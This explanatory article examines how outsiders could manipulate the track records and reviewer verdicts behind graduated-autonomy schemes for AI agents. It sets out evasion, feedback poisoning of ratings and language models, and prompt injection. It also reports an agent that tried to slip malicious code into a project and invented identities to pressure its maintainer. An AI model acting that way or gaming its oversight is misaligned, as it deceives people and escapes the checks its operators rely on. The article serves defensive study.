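# How Attackers Can Manipulate the Track Record Behind an AI System's Autonomy

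## Graduated autonomy and the attacker who supplies its data

Under graduated autonomy, an AI system gains or loses permission to act without approval according to its past performance. A new system starts with few permissions, such as reading data or drafting an action that a person must approve. If it performs well, the organisation that runs it promotes it to a higher level, where it may do more alone. If its work gets worse, the organisation demotes it to a lower level. The organisation bases both decisions on the track record, which is the stored history of cases, actions and verdicts. Many of those verdicts come from reviewers, the people who approve the system's actions or check its decisions.

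Graduated autonomy appeals most to organisations that run agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by calling software tools, such as reading customer files, paying refunds or changing firewall rules. An agent with full access can do a lot of damage, and an agent that can only read is not much use. Organisations can find a middle ground by basing an agent's access on its track record. But much of the data in that record comes from outside the organisation. For example, a mail filter's record is a list of its decisions about messages that strangers sent. Someone who wants the filter to have more or less freedom than its performance warrants could try to shape that record through the messages they send, without tampering with the filter itself.

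The attacker here is an outsider who can send data into the system's surroundings but cannot directly change its code, stored records or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The system has no hidden aims and works as its designers intended, using whatever evidence it receives.

### One published scheme

In 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, published *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a complete design of this kind for customers to adapt. The design's weights and thresholds are starting values, and the article reports no trial of them.

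The scheme gives each agent a score from 0 to 100 over a rolling window of its last 50 actions, so each new action pushes out the oldest. The total combines five scores. Accuracy (25 per cent) measures whether the agent completed its tasks correctly, and safety (20 per cent) measures whether it stayed within set boundaries and used only permitted tools. Consistency (20 per cent) measures how predictably it behaved, compliance (20 per cent) whether it reasoned before acting and kept to the guardrails, and efficiency (15 per cent) whether it avoided needless retries and waste.

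A weighted average can hide a low score on one component. An agent with 50 on safety and perfect scores on everything else would still total 90. AWS therefore also sets a minimum safety score, which high scores elsewhere cannot offset. It then uses the total to place the agent in one of four tiers.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1, Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
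| T2, Supervised | 41–70 | Write as well; a person approves high-risk actions |
| T3, Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify; anomalies go to a person for review |
| T4, Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything; people audit afterwards |

Every agent starts in T1, however well it did in testing. Promotion is slow because the agent's score has to stay above the promotion threshold for the entire window. That threshold is five points above the bottom of the higher tier, so an agent needs 76 to enter T3 and 96 to enter T4. An agent is demoted when its score falls below the bottom of its current tier. The gap between the two thresholds (hysteresis, in engineering) stops an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth between tiers. Demotion is immediate when safety falls below its floor or a check finds hostile instructions in the agent's data.

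A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tier. It runs outside the agent's process, checks every call against the current permissions and denies any that no rule allows, so enforcement does not depend on the agent's cooperation. After each action, the framework scores the outcome and writes an audit record of the agent's reasoning, the tool it chose, the result and the effect on the agent's score.

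Human operators directly affect the score because the rate at which they reject the agent's proposed actions caps its safety score. If they reject 30 per cent, safety cannot exceed 70. Safety makes up a fifth of the total, so such an agent can score at most 94, below the 96 it needs for T4. A small share of cases are planted tests with known answers, which provide another check that does not depend on operators.

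Another recent scheme, *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), grants autonomy skill by skill, from observing only, through drafting, to acting alone. An agent moves up when the share of its outputs needing human correction is low and has dropped below its level three windows earlier, when it passes a quality score if one is available, and when a person explicitly authorises the move. Demotion doesn't need human authorisation. Weber and Taneja note that a low correction rate may mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully.

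*AGENTCAP* (2026) reduces the whole record to a trust score t between 0 and 1. A normal outcome raises t to t + 0.01(1 − t), and an anomalous outcome multiplies it by 0.7. From the starting value of 0.8, three anomalies in a row lower an agent's score to 0.560, 0.392 and 0.274. The agent loses write access after the second and is moved to an isolated environment after the third. After a single anomaly, it needs 79 normal outcomes to return to 0.8. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) takes the general principle furthest, by letting access rights last only as long as an agent keeps up the required trust metrics.

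*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) tested a "promote slowly, demote at once" rule on 100 simulated histories. The rule combines trust, stability and risk into a readiness score and maps it to six levels of authority. Moving up a level takes three good readings in a row, while a fall of more than 0.10 between two readings cuts authority immediately. When the simulated agent degraded suddenly, the rule reacted in the same interval, two intervals sooner than a symmetric rule that was equally slow in both directions. When the same degradation was spread over 5 to 20 intervals, the rule left the agent with more authority than its readiness supported for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 intervals in the degradation phase, compared with about 10 for the symmetric rule. The simulation included no attacker and tested only one such rule on synthetic data,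 but a slow decline may still never trigger the immediate demotion that such a rule promises.

### Autonomy levels in a security operations centre

The problem is most severe in computer security, where the people a defence is meant to catch also supply some of its data. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools an organisation uses to watch its networks and respond to signs of attack. Detection software compares events such as logins, downloads and network connections with rules or a model of normal behaviour, and raises an alert when the evidence passes a set level, called the alert threshold. An alert about something harmless is a false positive, and a harmful event that raises no alert is a false negative.

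Alert triage is the work of deciding which alerts to close as harmless and which to escalate to a person for investigation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes it as the first stage of the workflow and notes that the vast majority of alerts do not correspond to threats that call for action. Triage is an obvious candidate for automation because the work is repetitive and there is far too much of it, but wrongly closing an alert as harmless can let an intruder stay.

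Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, adapted the levels of driving automation to this setting. At Level 0, analysts read the logs and respond by hand. At Level 1, software ranks alerts by severity and recommends steps, and the analyst decides. At Level 2, the system prepares a response, such as disconnecting an infected machine from the network, and waits for approval before acting on anything critical. At Level 3, it removes phishing emails, blocks hostile addresses and isolates machines on its own, while analysts supervise and step in for unusual cases. At Level 4, it runs nearly everything, including updates to its own detection models, while people audit and set policy.

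Mohsin and colleagues tie the level to a formula. Autonomy A depends on the complexity C of the task, its risk R and the analysts' trust T in the system, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

The λs are weights. Trust is a weighted average of how well the system explains itself, its performance history, and how certain it is, so the track record enters the formula through trust. The framework does not fix the weights, but as an illustration, take a fairly hard and risky task with C and R both at 0.8 and both λs at 0.5, and let the three ingredients of trust count equally. If the performance history improves from 0.4 to 1.0 and nothing else changes, trust rises by 0.2. If trust starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.7, autonomy goes from 0.60 to 0.76, which moves the system from Level 2 to Level 3 even though the task is as risky as before.

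The researchers tested the framework in a simulated port with attack and defence teams and an AI assistant called CyberAlly, which they built on an OpenAI language model. Analysts at first verified everything the assistant suggested. As it proved accurate, they let it handle phishing and routine alerts at Level 2 and some low-risk tasks at Level 3. Mohsin and colleagues report that the share of false positives fell from 70 to 35 per cent. Analysts' approvals and corrections also went into the assistant's knowledge base, so the same feedback affected both its autonomy and its later judgements. The attackers targeted the port's depth sensors, conveyor belt and trains. None of the scenarios included an attempt to manipulate the analysts' trust in the assistant, so the trial shows how that trust grows in a cooperative setting but not how it holds up in a hostile one.

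*REFINE* (2026) describes a more recent system with an explicit feedback path, in which a triage agent learns from how an organisation's analysts resolved earlier alerts. The system then widens the range of false positives that the agent may close alone, but only if the agent catches every high-risk alert in a set of cases used to improve it. This condition is demanding, but it covers only the cases in that set.

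### From input to permission

Suppose someone outside the organisation tries a series of logins. The login server records them, and a detector raises an alert. The AI system gathers context and closes the alert as harmless. A reviewer may or may not check the decision. The verdict goes into the track record and the score changes slightly. After enough such cases, the system's permissions change.

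| Stage | What happens | What an outsider can influence by sending data |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Servers and sensors record logins, traffic, emails and files | Part of the content, directly |
| Alert | A detector weighs the input against its alert threshold | Which alerts appear, and how many |
| Action | The AI system closes, escalates or responds | The evidence behind the decision |
| Verdict | A reviewer, a test or a later event marks the action right or wrong | The evidence the reviewer reads, and how busy the reviewer is |
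| Score | A formula adds up the stored verdicts | Nothing directly; only the cases and verdicts that go in |
| Permission | A rule compares the score with thresholds | Nothing directly; only the score |

Most engineering effort in these schemes goes into the lower rows of the table. Sato, in an Internet-Draft (a working document that anyone may submit to the internet's standards body, not a standard), proposes to score agents from signed records that the agents cannot modify. This is a sensible protection against an agent or intruder who would alter past records. A signature shows that nobody has changed an entry since it was made, but not that the entry described events fairly. An outsider can influence what the entry says before anyone signs it. The outsider can also influence which cases turn up, and a clean record on cases that an opponent picked proves less than an equally clean one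 on random cases.

The verdict row matters most because it looks like an independent check. In the conceptual paper *Accountable partial understanding*, which uses a SOC agent as one example, Dykstra (2026) argues that attackers can target the interpretation of a system's goals, the evidence it uses, the authority it holds and the understanding of the people who supervise it. An outsider can do this without breaking into the agent, by shaping the signals that trigger its actions or timing an intrusion for when supervisors have too many alerts. Dykstra considers the danger greatest when the workflow that benefits from a conclusion also produces or selects the evidence for it. This is the case when a reviewer reads the AI system's own summary of an alert. If misleading data led the system to the wrong answer, the summary will probably lead the reviewer there too, and the record will show two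 agreeing judgements even though the reviewer's was not independent.

The gap between events and the record of them is much older than language models. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, studied network intrusion detection systems, which copy network traffic and search it for signs of attack. Such a monitor has to predict what the receiving machine will do with each packet of data. It often can't, because it sits at a different point on the network, may run different software, and has no simple way to detect whether the other machine has run out of memory and is discarding packets. The monitor may therefore accept packets that the protected machine rejects, or reject packets that it accepts. An attacker can exploit these differences to make the monitor record a different conversation from the one the protected machine receives. Ptacek and Newsham tested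 four of the most popular commercial products and found all of them vulnerable to every class of attack they tried.

They also noted that a passive monitor fails open, meaning that traffic keeps flowing unmonitored if the monitor crashes or runs out of resources. Those products are long gone, but the point still applies to any AI system that judges events from logs. Its decision can be reasonable given the log, and a careful reviewer with the same log would agree, yet both can be wrong about what happened on the machine.

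### Kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) sets out in full the standard way to classify attacks on learning systems, which goes back to work at Berkeley. It models the situation as a game in which the defender chooses a learning method and the attacker chooses how to contaminate the training data, the data the system will later judge, or both. The system learns from the training data, and its answers on the later data determine who wins.

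They first distinguish attacks by influence. A *causative* attack targets training and changes what the system learns. An *exploratory* attack targets the system in use, leaving the learned model alone and either manipulating the inputs it has to judge or probing it for information. They then distinguish attacks by the harm intended. Some attackers want harmful events to pass as normal, while others want to cause so many errors that the defence becomes useless. Huang and colleagues later added breaches of privacy as a further kind of harm, which plays little part here. Attacks also range from targeted ones, aimed at a particular message or event, to indiscriminate ones.

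These distinctions can combine in different ways. Huang and colleagues describe a detector on a backbone network that learned from traffic an attacker had padded, and then failed to notice a flood aimed at one destination. The attacker interfered with training to cause a miss. They also describe messages that taught a spam filter to reject legitimate mail. This attack also interfered with training, but it caused disruption, since users who keep losing real mail are likely to switch the filter off. The ordinary spammer who disguises an advertisement attacks the filter in use and hopes for a miss.

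Two shorter terms cover most of this ground. Poisoning means supplying data that a system later learns from, so that its future judgements change. Evasion means shaping a single input so that the system misjudges it, without changing what it has learned. (Ptacek and Newsham use "evasion" more narrowly, for slipping packets past a monitor.)

Graduated autonomy blurs the line between evasion and poisoning. Under the standard classification, an outsider can attack a model that never retrains only while it is in use. But the system around the model still learns, because every verdict changes the agent's score and the score affects what the agent may do next. When a misleading case fools both the agent and the reviewer, it enters the track record as a success, so an attack that evades the model also, in effect, poisons the promotion rule. An attacker can also use the score to disrupt the SOC.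 Verdicts that wrongly count against a useful agent push it towards demotion, which returns its work to the people in the SOC.

Prompt injection is a different attack, in which someone hides instructions in data that a language model reads, hoping the model will follow them. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, a 2025 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, traces the problem to the design of language models, which take in trusted instructions and untrusted data in one stream with no mechanism to mark which is which. The essay uses a military description of decision-making as a loop (observe, orient, decide, act). It places prompt injection in the observe step and the poisoning of training data in the orient step, possibly months before anyone uses the system.

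An outsider can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes how fabricated or one-sided evidence distorts an agent's beliefs, and calls this a shift from manipulating prompts to manipulating evidence. This matters for a track record because a defender can look for an injected instruction, which doesn't belong in the data, while misleading evidence may consist entirely of real events that someone arranged.

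Some models misbehave without any attacker's involvement. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) reports an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026. During a test of hacking skills, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The track record of such a system might mislead because the system behaves well only while it is observed. The remedies then concern the model, whereas they concern the data when a hostile outsider manipulates the record of an honest system. The two cases can look alike in the logs, so an organisation that finds a suspiciously good record may not know at first which one it has.

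### Documented cases

Searches of news coverage, the open web and research preprints up to early December 2026 found no public case in which an outsider steered a decision to promote an AI system. The searches did not cover AI incident registers, so a case may exist there. Even if none does, that is weak evidence of safety, because most published graduated autonomy schemes date from 2026 and few organisations can have run one for long. A steered promotion would also be hard to recognise, because the system's record would look good.

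Attackers build up false reputations in other settings. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial catalogue, includes an entry from MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. The entry describes people who publish harmless AI models and software packages, gather downloads and favourable ratings, and later release a malicious update. It rates the technique as "demonstrated". With this technique, though, the reputation belongs to the attacker's own product and leads others to adopt it.

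The closest match to a steered promotion comes from a laboratory experiment. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) tested groups of AI agents that use trust scores to limit the influence of a bad member. The scores were set during a warm-up phase and then stayed fixed. An attacking agent gave correct answers during the warm-up and then turned against the group. Its success rate reached 0.61 to 0.95, depending on the language model, well above the rate in groups without trust scores. This attacker was a group member earning trust for itself, not an outsider sending data to somebody else's system. The failure is still similar, because a good early record gave the attacker influence that its later conduct could not take away. Letting the scores change occasionally after the warm-up cut the attacker's success rate from 0.83 to 0.35 with GPT-5 mini and from 0.95 to 0.15 with GPT-OSS-120B. Both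 rates were still higher than when the same models had no trust scores and faced an attacker that did not build a good record first.

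## What a clean record proves when the cases are not random

An organisation that promotes an AI system on its track record relies on an argument that it may never write down. The system has done well on past cases, so it will seldom fail on future ones. The argument needs four premises:

1. The verdicts in the record are true.
2. If the system had failed, somebody would have noticed.
3. Future cases will resemble past ones.
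4. The standard of judgement has stayed fixed.

If any of these four is false, the system may fail often despite a clean record. Even if all four are true, the record has to be very long before it proves much.

### How much fifty clean cases prove

Suppose a system fails on each case with probability p, and the cases are independent, so a failure on one makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of n cases in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would give a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value that survives is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, and it solves

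(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. This is the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a disaster with some procedure, for series of more than 30 patients. The exact formula gives these bounds:

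| Clean cases in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The AWS scheme scores an agent on its last 50 actions. Even if all 50 were perfect, the agent could still be failing about one time in 17. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, criticise the common practice of trusting an agent after only ten clean approvals, which cannot exclude a failure rate of 25.9 per cent. They calculate that this is 3 to 15 times less evidence than the operator's own stated policy requires. According to *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, claiming a damage rate below 1 per cent requires a few hundred clean runs for each test condition.

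A rolling window weakens the evidence further, because the 5 per cent convention applies to a single run of cases fixed in advance. With a rolling window, the agent gets another chance to complete a clean run with every action. An agent that fails 5.8 per cent of the time will eventually produce 50 clean actions in a row, on average after about 330 actions, and a rule that promotes agents at their first clean window would then promote it.

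The cases also have to be independent. Fifty nearly identical alerts are closer to one case than to fifty, since a system that gets one right will probably get them all right. Failures can cluster for the same reason. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hidden condition that decides every attempt in a campaign. Two steps that each succeed with probability r then both succeed with probability r, rather than the r² expected if they were independent.

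In one kind of safety test, evaluators split a dangerous task into steps and try the agent on each one. Suppose the agent fails all ten tries at each of four steps. If every failure sends it back to the start, these results support, at 97.5 per cent confidence, the claim that it has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the whole task within 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress after a failure, they support that claim for only 10 attempts. The number of attempts matters in security too. Even if a system fails on only one case in a thousand, an attacker who gets a thousand independent tries has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

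Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion by a different calculation in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failure should give it only a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours. For separate trials, the expected success rate after n successes out of n is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after 50 successes the next trial still has a 1.9 per cent chance of failing. Greater confidence requires other grounds, and Littlewood and Strigini found that these would have to be very strong. An observer who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably last a million hours must essentially have believed it before the test.

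### Wrong verdicts and missing ones

These bounds apply only to failures that reach the record. If reviewers recognise only half of the system's failures, 50 clean verdicts are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 11.6 per cent, instead of 5.8. Even that figure holds only if reviewers are equally likely to miss any failure. An attacker would prefer cases in which the reviewer makes the same mistake as the system, and the failure rate on those cases can't be estimated from clean verdicts, however many there are.

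Other failures go unrecorded because nobody looks for them. Analysts in a security operations center investigate the alerts an AI system escalates, but they have little reason to reopen the ones it closes. If the system wrongly closes an alert and nobody reopens it, the decision enters the record as a success.

Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias. Doctors usually give patients a definitive test only if a first test looks bad, so they learn much less about the patients whose first test looked fine. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

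Among the people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 per cent. But only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans had biopsies. If the other 360 have cancer at the same rate, the scan missed about 50 cancers, not 5. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way raises the number of cancers caught from 50 to about 67. The scan would therefore have caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57 per cent.

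A track record can be even more misleading than the uncorrected medical figure, because it counts unchecked decisions as correct, whereas the medical calculation leaves unchecked patients out. If the scans were triage decisions, the record would show 5 wrong closures in 400, an error rate of 1.25 per cent, when the better estimate is 50 in 400, or 12.5 per cent. An organisation that checks one closed alert in ten at random, and counts the rest as correct, will record a tenth of the real error rate.

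The organisation could correct the figure, as medical statisticians do, but the correction is unreliable when checks uncover few missed cases, and a good system produces few. In the cancer example, finding two cancers instead of five among the 40 biopsies would raise the corrected figure from 57 to 77 per cent, and finding none would raise it to 100. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported catching 100 per cent of cases after correction, but a single missed case would have lowered that figure to 70.

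The standard correction also works only if nothing except the test result affects who gets a check. In a SOC, reviewers reopen alerts that look odd, and attackers try to look normal. Reviewers may therefore be least likely to check the alerts that most need it. Trained researchers often overlook much simpler forms of the bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54 per cent of 112 studies in major medical journals.

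Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from observing the outcome that would show whether it was right. A bank finds out whether a borrower will repay only if it makes the loan, and an employer finds out how well a candidate works only after hiring them. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) discusses these as cases of "selective labels", where one of the possible decisions leaves no outcome to observe. Similarly, when an AI system blocks a connection, the organisation may never learn what the connection would have done.

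### When future cases are different

Even perfect verdicts on every past case would describe only those cases. Littlewood and Strigini warn that predicting a program's reliability from tests requires test cases that are statistically representative of the inputs it will receive in use. Strictly speaking, a program has a reliability only in a particular environment. The same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and in 1993 they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need a comparable assumption for AI, that agents will succeed no more often in deployment than in testing, and they say the testing cannot check it.

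How clean a record looks depends heavily on the mix of cases. Suppose an AI system makes errors on 1 per cent of routine cases and 30 per cent of hard ones. These numbers are illustrative, but *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which drew on a survey and interviews with teams that run agents, reports that correctness failures do grow with task complexity.

| 1,000 cases | Errors on routine cases | Errors on hard cases | Overall error rate |
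|---|---|---|---|
| 980 routine, 20 hard | 9.8 | 6 | 1.6% |
| 700 routine, 300 hard | 7 | 90 | 9.7% |

The system is equally capable in both rows and the table counts every error, but the error rate in the second row is six times as high because the mix of cases differs. An organisation that came to trust the system on the first mix and then gave it the second would see far more errors than it expected. The problem could easily go unnoticed in a 50-action window. With 49 routine cases and one hard one, the system has a 43 per cent chance of making no errors. With 35 routine and 15 hard, the chance is about one in 300.

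The mix of cases can change without any attacker. Organisations promote a system to give it new work, so promotion itself makes the old record less representative. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) adds that reliability can degrade without anyone noticing as conditions move away from those of the original tests, and recommends stricter reliability requirements for agents that act with more autonomy. An outsider who can send the system data also has some control over the mix and can change it deliberately.

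Keeping separate records for routine and hard cases would help, but the rule of three then applies to each record. If only 20 of a system's 1,000 clean cases were hard, its failure rate on hard cases could still be 14 per cent. Somebody also has to decide which cases are hard before seeing how they turn out.

The system also has to stay the same for its record to remain good evidence. Littlewood and Strigini point out that repairing a program can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make it. A clean run before the repair is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the program is afterwards. The same is true when a team replaces the language model inside an agent but keeps the agent's old score.

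### A standard that moves

A score that combines verdicts from different months is meaningful only if the verdicts were based on the same standard throughout. Under the AWS scheme, for example, an agent's safety score can rise simply because operators become more lenient and reject fewer of its actions.

Standards can also become stricter. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) observes that people may class an event as a security breach only after it has happened, because whoever wrote the requirements did not foresee it. Before then, a reviewer could have approved the same behaviour many times, correctly under the old standard. Those approvals stay in the record unless somebody revises them.

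### When an opponent chooses the cases

Littlewood and colleagues also asked whether the mathematics of reliability could carry over to security. Accidental faults show up as people use a program, so hours of use are a fair measure of how thoroughly it has been tested. Hours are a much weaker measure for deliberate attacks, because a system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. Littlewood and colleagues proposed measuring attackers' effort instead, including money, time and skill, and asking how much it takes to cause a breach.

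They called the work tentative, and it is hard to apply in practice because an organisation can count its clean days but usually doesn't know how many of them included a serious attempted attack. Attackers may also do some of their work by studying a different system, where the defender can't see them.

Rare faults also matter more when somebody is looking for them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such faults hardly matter in ordinary use, but an attacker who learns of one can trigger it deliberately.

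Game theorists have studied this kind of contest since the 1960s. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether an inspectee keeps to the rules, and the inspectee can plan violations around the checks. In an early paper, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who could examine a fixed number of items, such as weapons from an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. He warned that the inspectee may tamper with the population from which the inspector draws the sample. In statistical terms, as Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) explain in *Inspection games*, a hypothesis test becomes a game once the inspectee can manipulate the data.

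von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solved a general version of Dresher's game. The inspector has fewer inspections than there are time periods, and catches a violation only by inspecting in the period when it happens. Take ten periods, one inspection and one planned violation, and let a catch and a miss be equally important. The inspector should then inspect in the first period with probability 1/11. This is slightly less than 1/10 because the inspectee can see when the inspection has been used up, after which a violation is safe. Even with the inspector playing perfectly, a violation in the first period goes undetected ten times out of eleven.

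In von Stengel's solution, the inspector's best strategy depends only on how many periods and inspections remain, so earlier clean inspections make no difference. That is awkward for graduated autonomy, which relaxes the checks after a clean stretch. The comparison is a little unfair, because von Stengel's inspector knows the inspectee's incentives from the start, whereas an organisation with a new AI system has to find out how competent it is. The record helps with that, but evidence that the system is competent gives no reason to expect fewer attacks on it.

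Inspections can also deter violations if violators are penalised when caught. In Avenhaus's (2004) model, from *Applications of Inspection Games*, the inspectee obeys the rules when the chance of detection exceeds d/(b + d), where d is the gain from an undetected violation and b is the penalty for a detected one. If b and d are equal, the inspector has to catch more than half of all violations. An anonymous outsider who sends misleading data to an AI system may lose almost nothing when caught, so b would be close to zero and only near-certain detection would deter them. Demoting the system wouldn't deter them either, because the organisation that uses it bears the loss. Random audits may therefore reveal failures without discouraging the people who cause them.

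Predictable checks are weaker still. Avenhaus discusses complaints that Munich's ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. He suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

### Is quick demotion enough?

A defender of graduated autonomy could accept all this and reply that an organisation doesn't have to prove a failure rate below 0.1 per cent in advance if it can demote the system at the first sign of trouble. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) gives this reply some theoretical support. It proves that a finite test followed by irrevocable approval cannot bound later harm if an attacker keeps access, whereas monitoring that can revoke approval can limit it. Quick demotion works well for many tasks. If a mail filter starts sending customers'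 messages to the spam folder, the customers will complain, and staff can demote the filter and recover the messages the same day.

But quick demotion works only for failures that somebody sees and that the organisation can undo. Singh's result on monitoring has similar conditions, since it needs trusted reports of outcomes and does not cover irreversible events before an alarm. A SOC often meets neither condition. A wrongly closed alert that nobody reopens doesn't change the score, so it cannot trigger a demotion. If reviewers catch one failure in ten, the system will on average fail nine times unnoticed before they catch one. Staff can then restore a firewall rule that the system changed, but some of the damage may be permanent, for example if an intruder has already copied customer records.

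## Poisoned feedback and false verdicts in the record

Promotion and demotion both depend on verdicts, which in many services come from the public. People click "not spam", give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up or rate an app out of five stars. Feedback poisoning means corrupting the verdicts used to train a system or update its trust score.

False verdicts change how a model behaves if it retrains on them. If the verdicts only go into the track record, the system behaves as before, but the record misstates how well it performs. Suppose spammers send a mail provider thousands of false "not spam" clicks. A filter that retrains on clicks will start to let more spam through. A filter that never retrains will work as before, but it will look too strict if its score counts each click as a complaint about blocked mail.

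An organisation can often tell whether an attacker has poisoned the model or its record by testing the system on a fixed set of cases with known answers, like the planted tests in the AWS scheme. A poisoned model will do worse than it used to, provided the set includes the kind of case the attacker cares about, while a system with only a poisoned record will do as well as before. Problems are harder to notice when the same clicks both train the model and determine its score. The spam filter learns to pass the spammers' mail, the spammers' accounts confirm that the mail was fine, and the score can rise while the filter gets worse.

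### Campaigns against live services

Email providers have long dealt with mass false ratings. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) analysed four months of voting data from a large webmail provider. Spammers had taken over many accounts and were using bots to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The votes were meant to change how the filter treated later messages, and they let the spammers keep sending from the same addresses for longer. The paper's new detection method, which looks for clusters of accounts, found 1.1 million that were probably compromised.

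*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a first-hand account of Google's defences against abuse, reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead the Gmail filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". There were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how many messages were involved or how far any attempt succeeded.

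Other campaigns target only the record. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app on the Apple and Google app stores, so new users saw a lower rating for an app that had not changed. Bursztein also describes attackers who gave legitimate content fake likes, either to cover their tracks or to get Google to penalise an innocent owner. Similarly, if an AI system is demoted when its ratings look rigged, an attacker could get it demoted by rigging them in its favour.

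Comparable first-hand figures for 2025 and 2026 are scarce. Most of the recent evidence comes from experiments and simulations, which show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone does it.

### Ratings that retrain a language model

Chatbot providers often collect users' ratings and periodically retrain their models on them. This has seemed fairly safe because millions of honest ratings should outweigh a few malicious ones, people thought the training mainly affected tone and style, and users can rate a model's answers but not write them.

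In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could still change what a model states as fact. The attacker phrases requests so that the model sometimes produces a false statement, and gives a thumbs-up when it does. Training then makes the statement more likely, and the researchers tested whether this change carries over to people who ask in the normal way.

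The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and 2,000 rated examples. The attacker supplied 200 of these, and the rest came from a public dataset that stood in for honest feedback. The training method, KTO, makes answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely.

Hillel and colleagues first had the model choose between a true and a false answer. It picked the false statement about an invented animal 5 per cent of the time before the attack and 51 or 65 per cent afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34 to about 81 per cent, and for code with a known security flaw it reached 53 per cent. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine quality check would probably have missed the attack.

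Results on open questions were more mixed. The model wrote the insecure code in 60 per cent of its answers, but on the animal and the financial news it reverted to what it had learned earlier. In a preliminary run, false statements appeared in 16 per cent of open answers only after the attacker had supplied 5,000 of the 10,000 examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to push a model towards something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. If they are right, an agent that chooses between two familiar actions, such as closing an alert and escalating it, may be closer to the insecure-code case, though they did not test such an agent.

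The result also depends on the training method. With DPO, a common alternative that learns from pairs of answers, the figures were only 11 per cent when the model had to choose and 5 per cent in open answers. This effect is much weaker than the main result, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable. They tested only small open models and note that commercial providers may have safeguards they could not evaluate. They call for better auditing of user feedback and more robust training methods, but did not test any defence.

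Their most worrying finding is that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the total. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the poisoned examples all favour the same behaviour, while honest feedback is mostly about other things and so does not counteract them. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had measured the danger by share, showing that an attacker with access to 1 per cent of the training messages could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless. On a large service, 100 ratings would be far less than 1 per cent of all feedback.

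### Likes that decide what an agent sees

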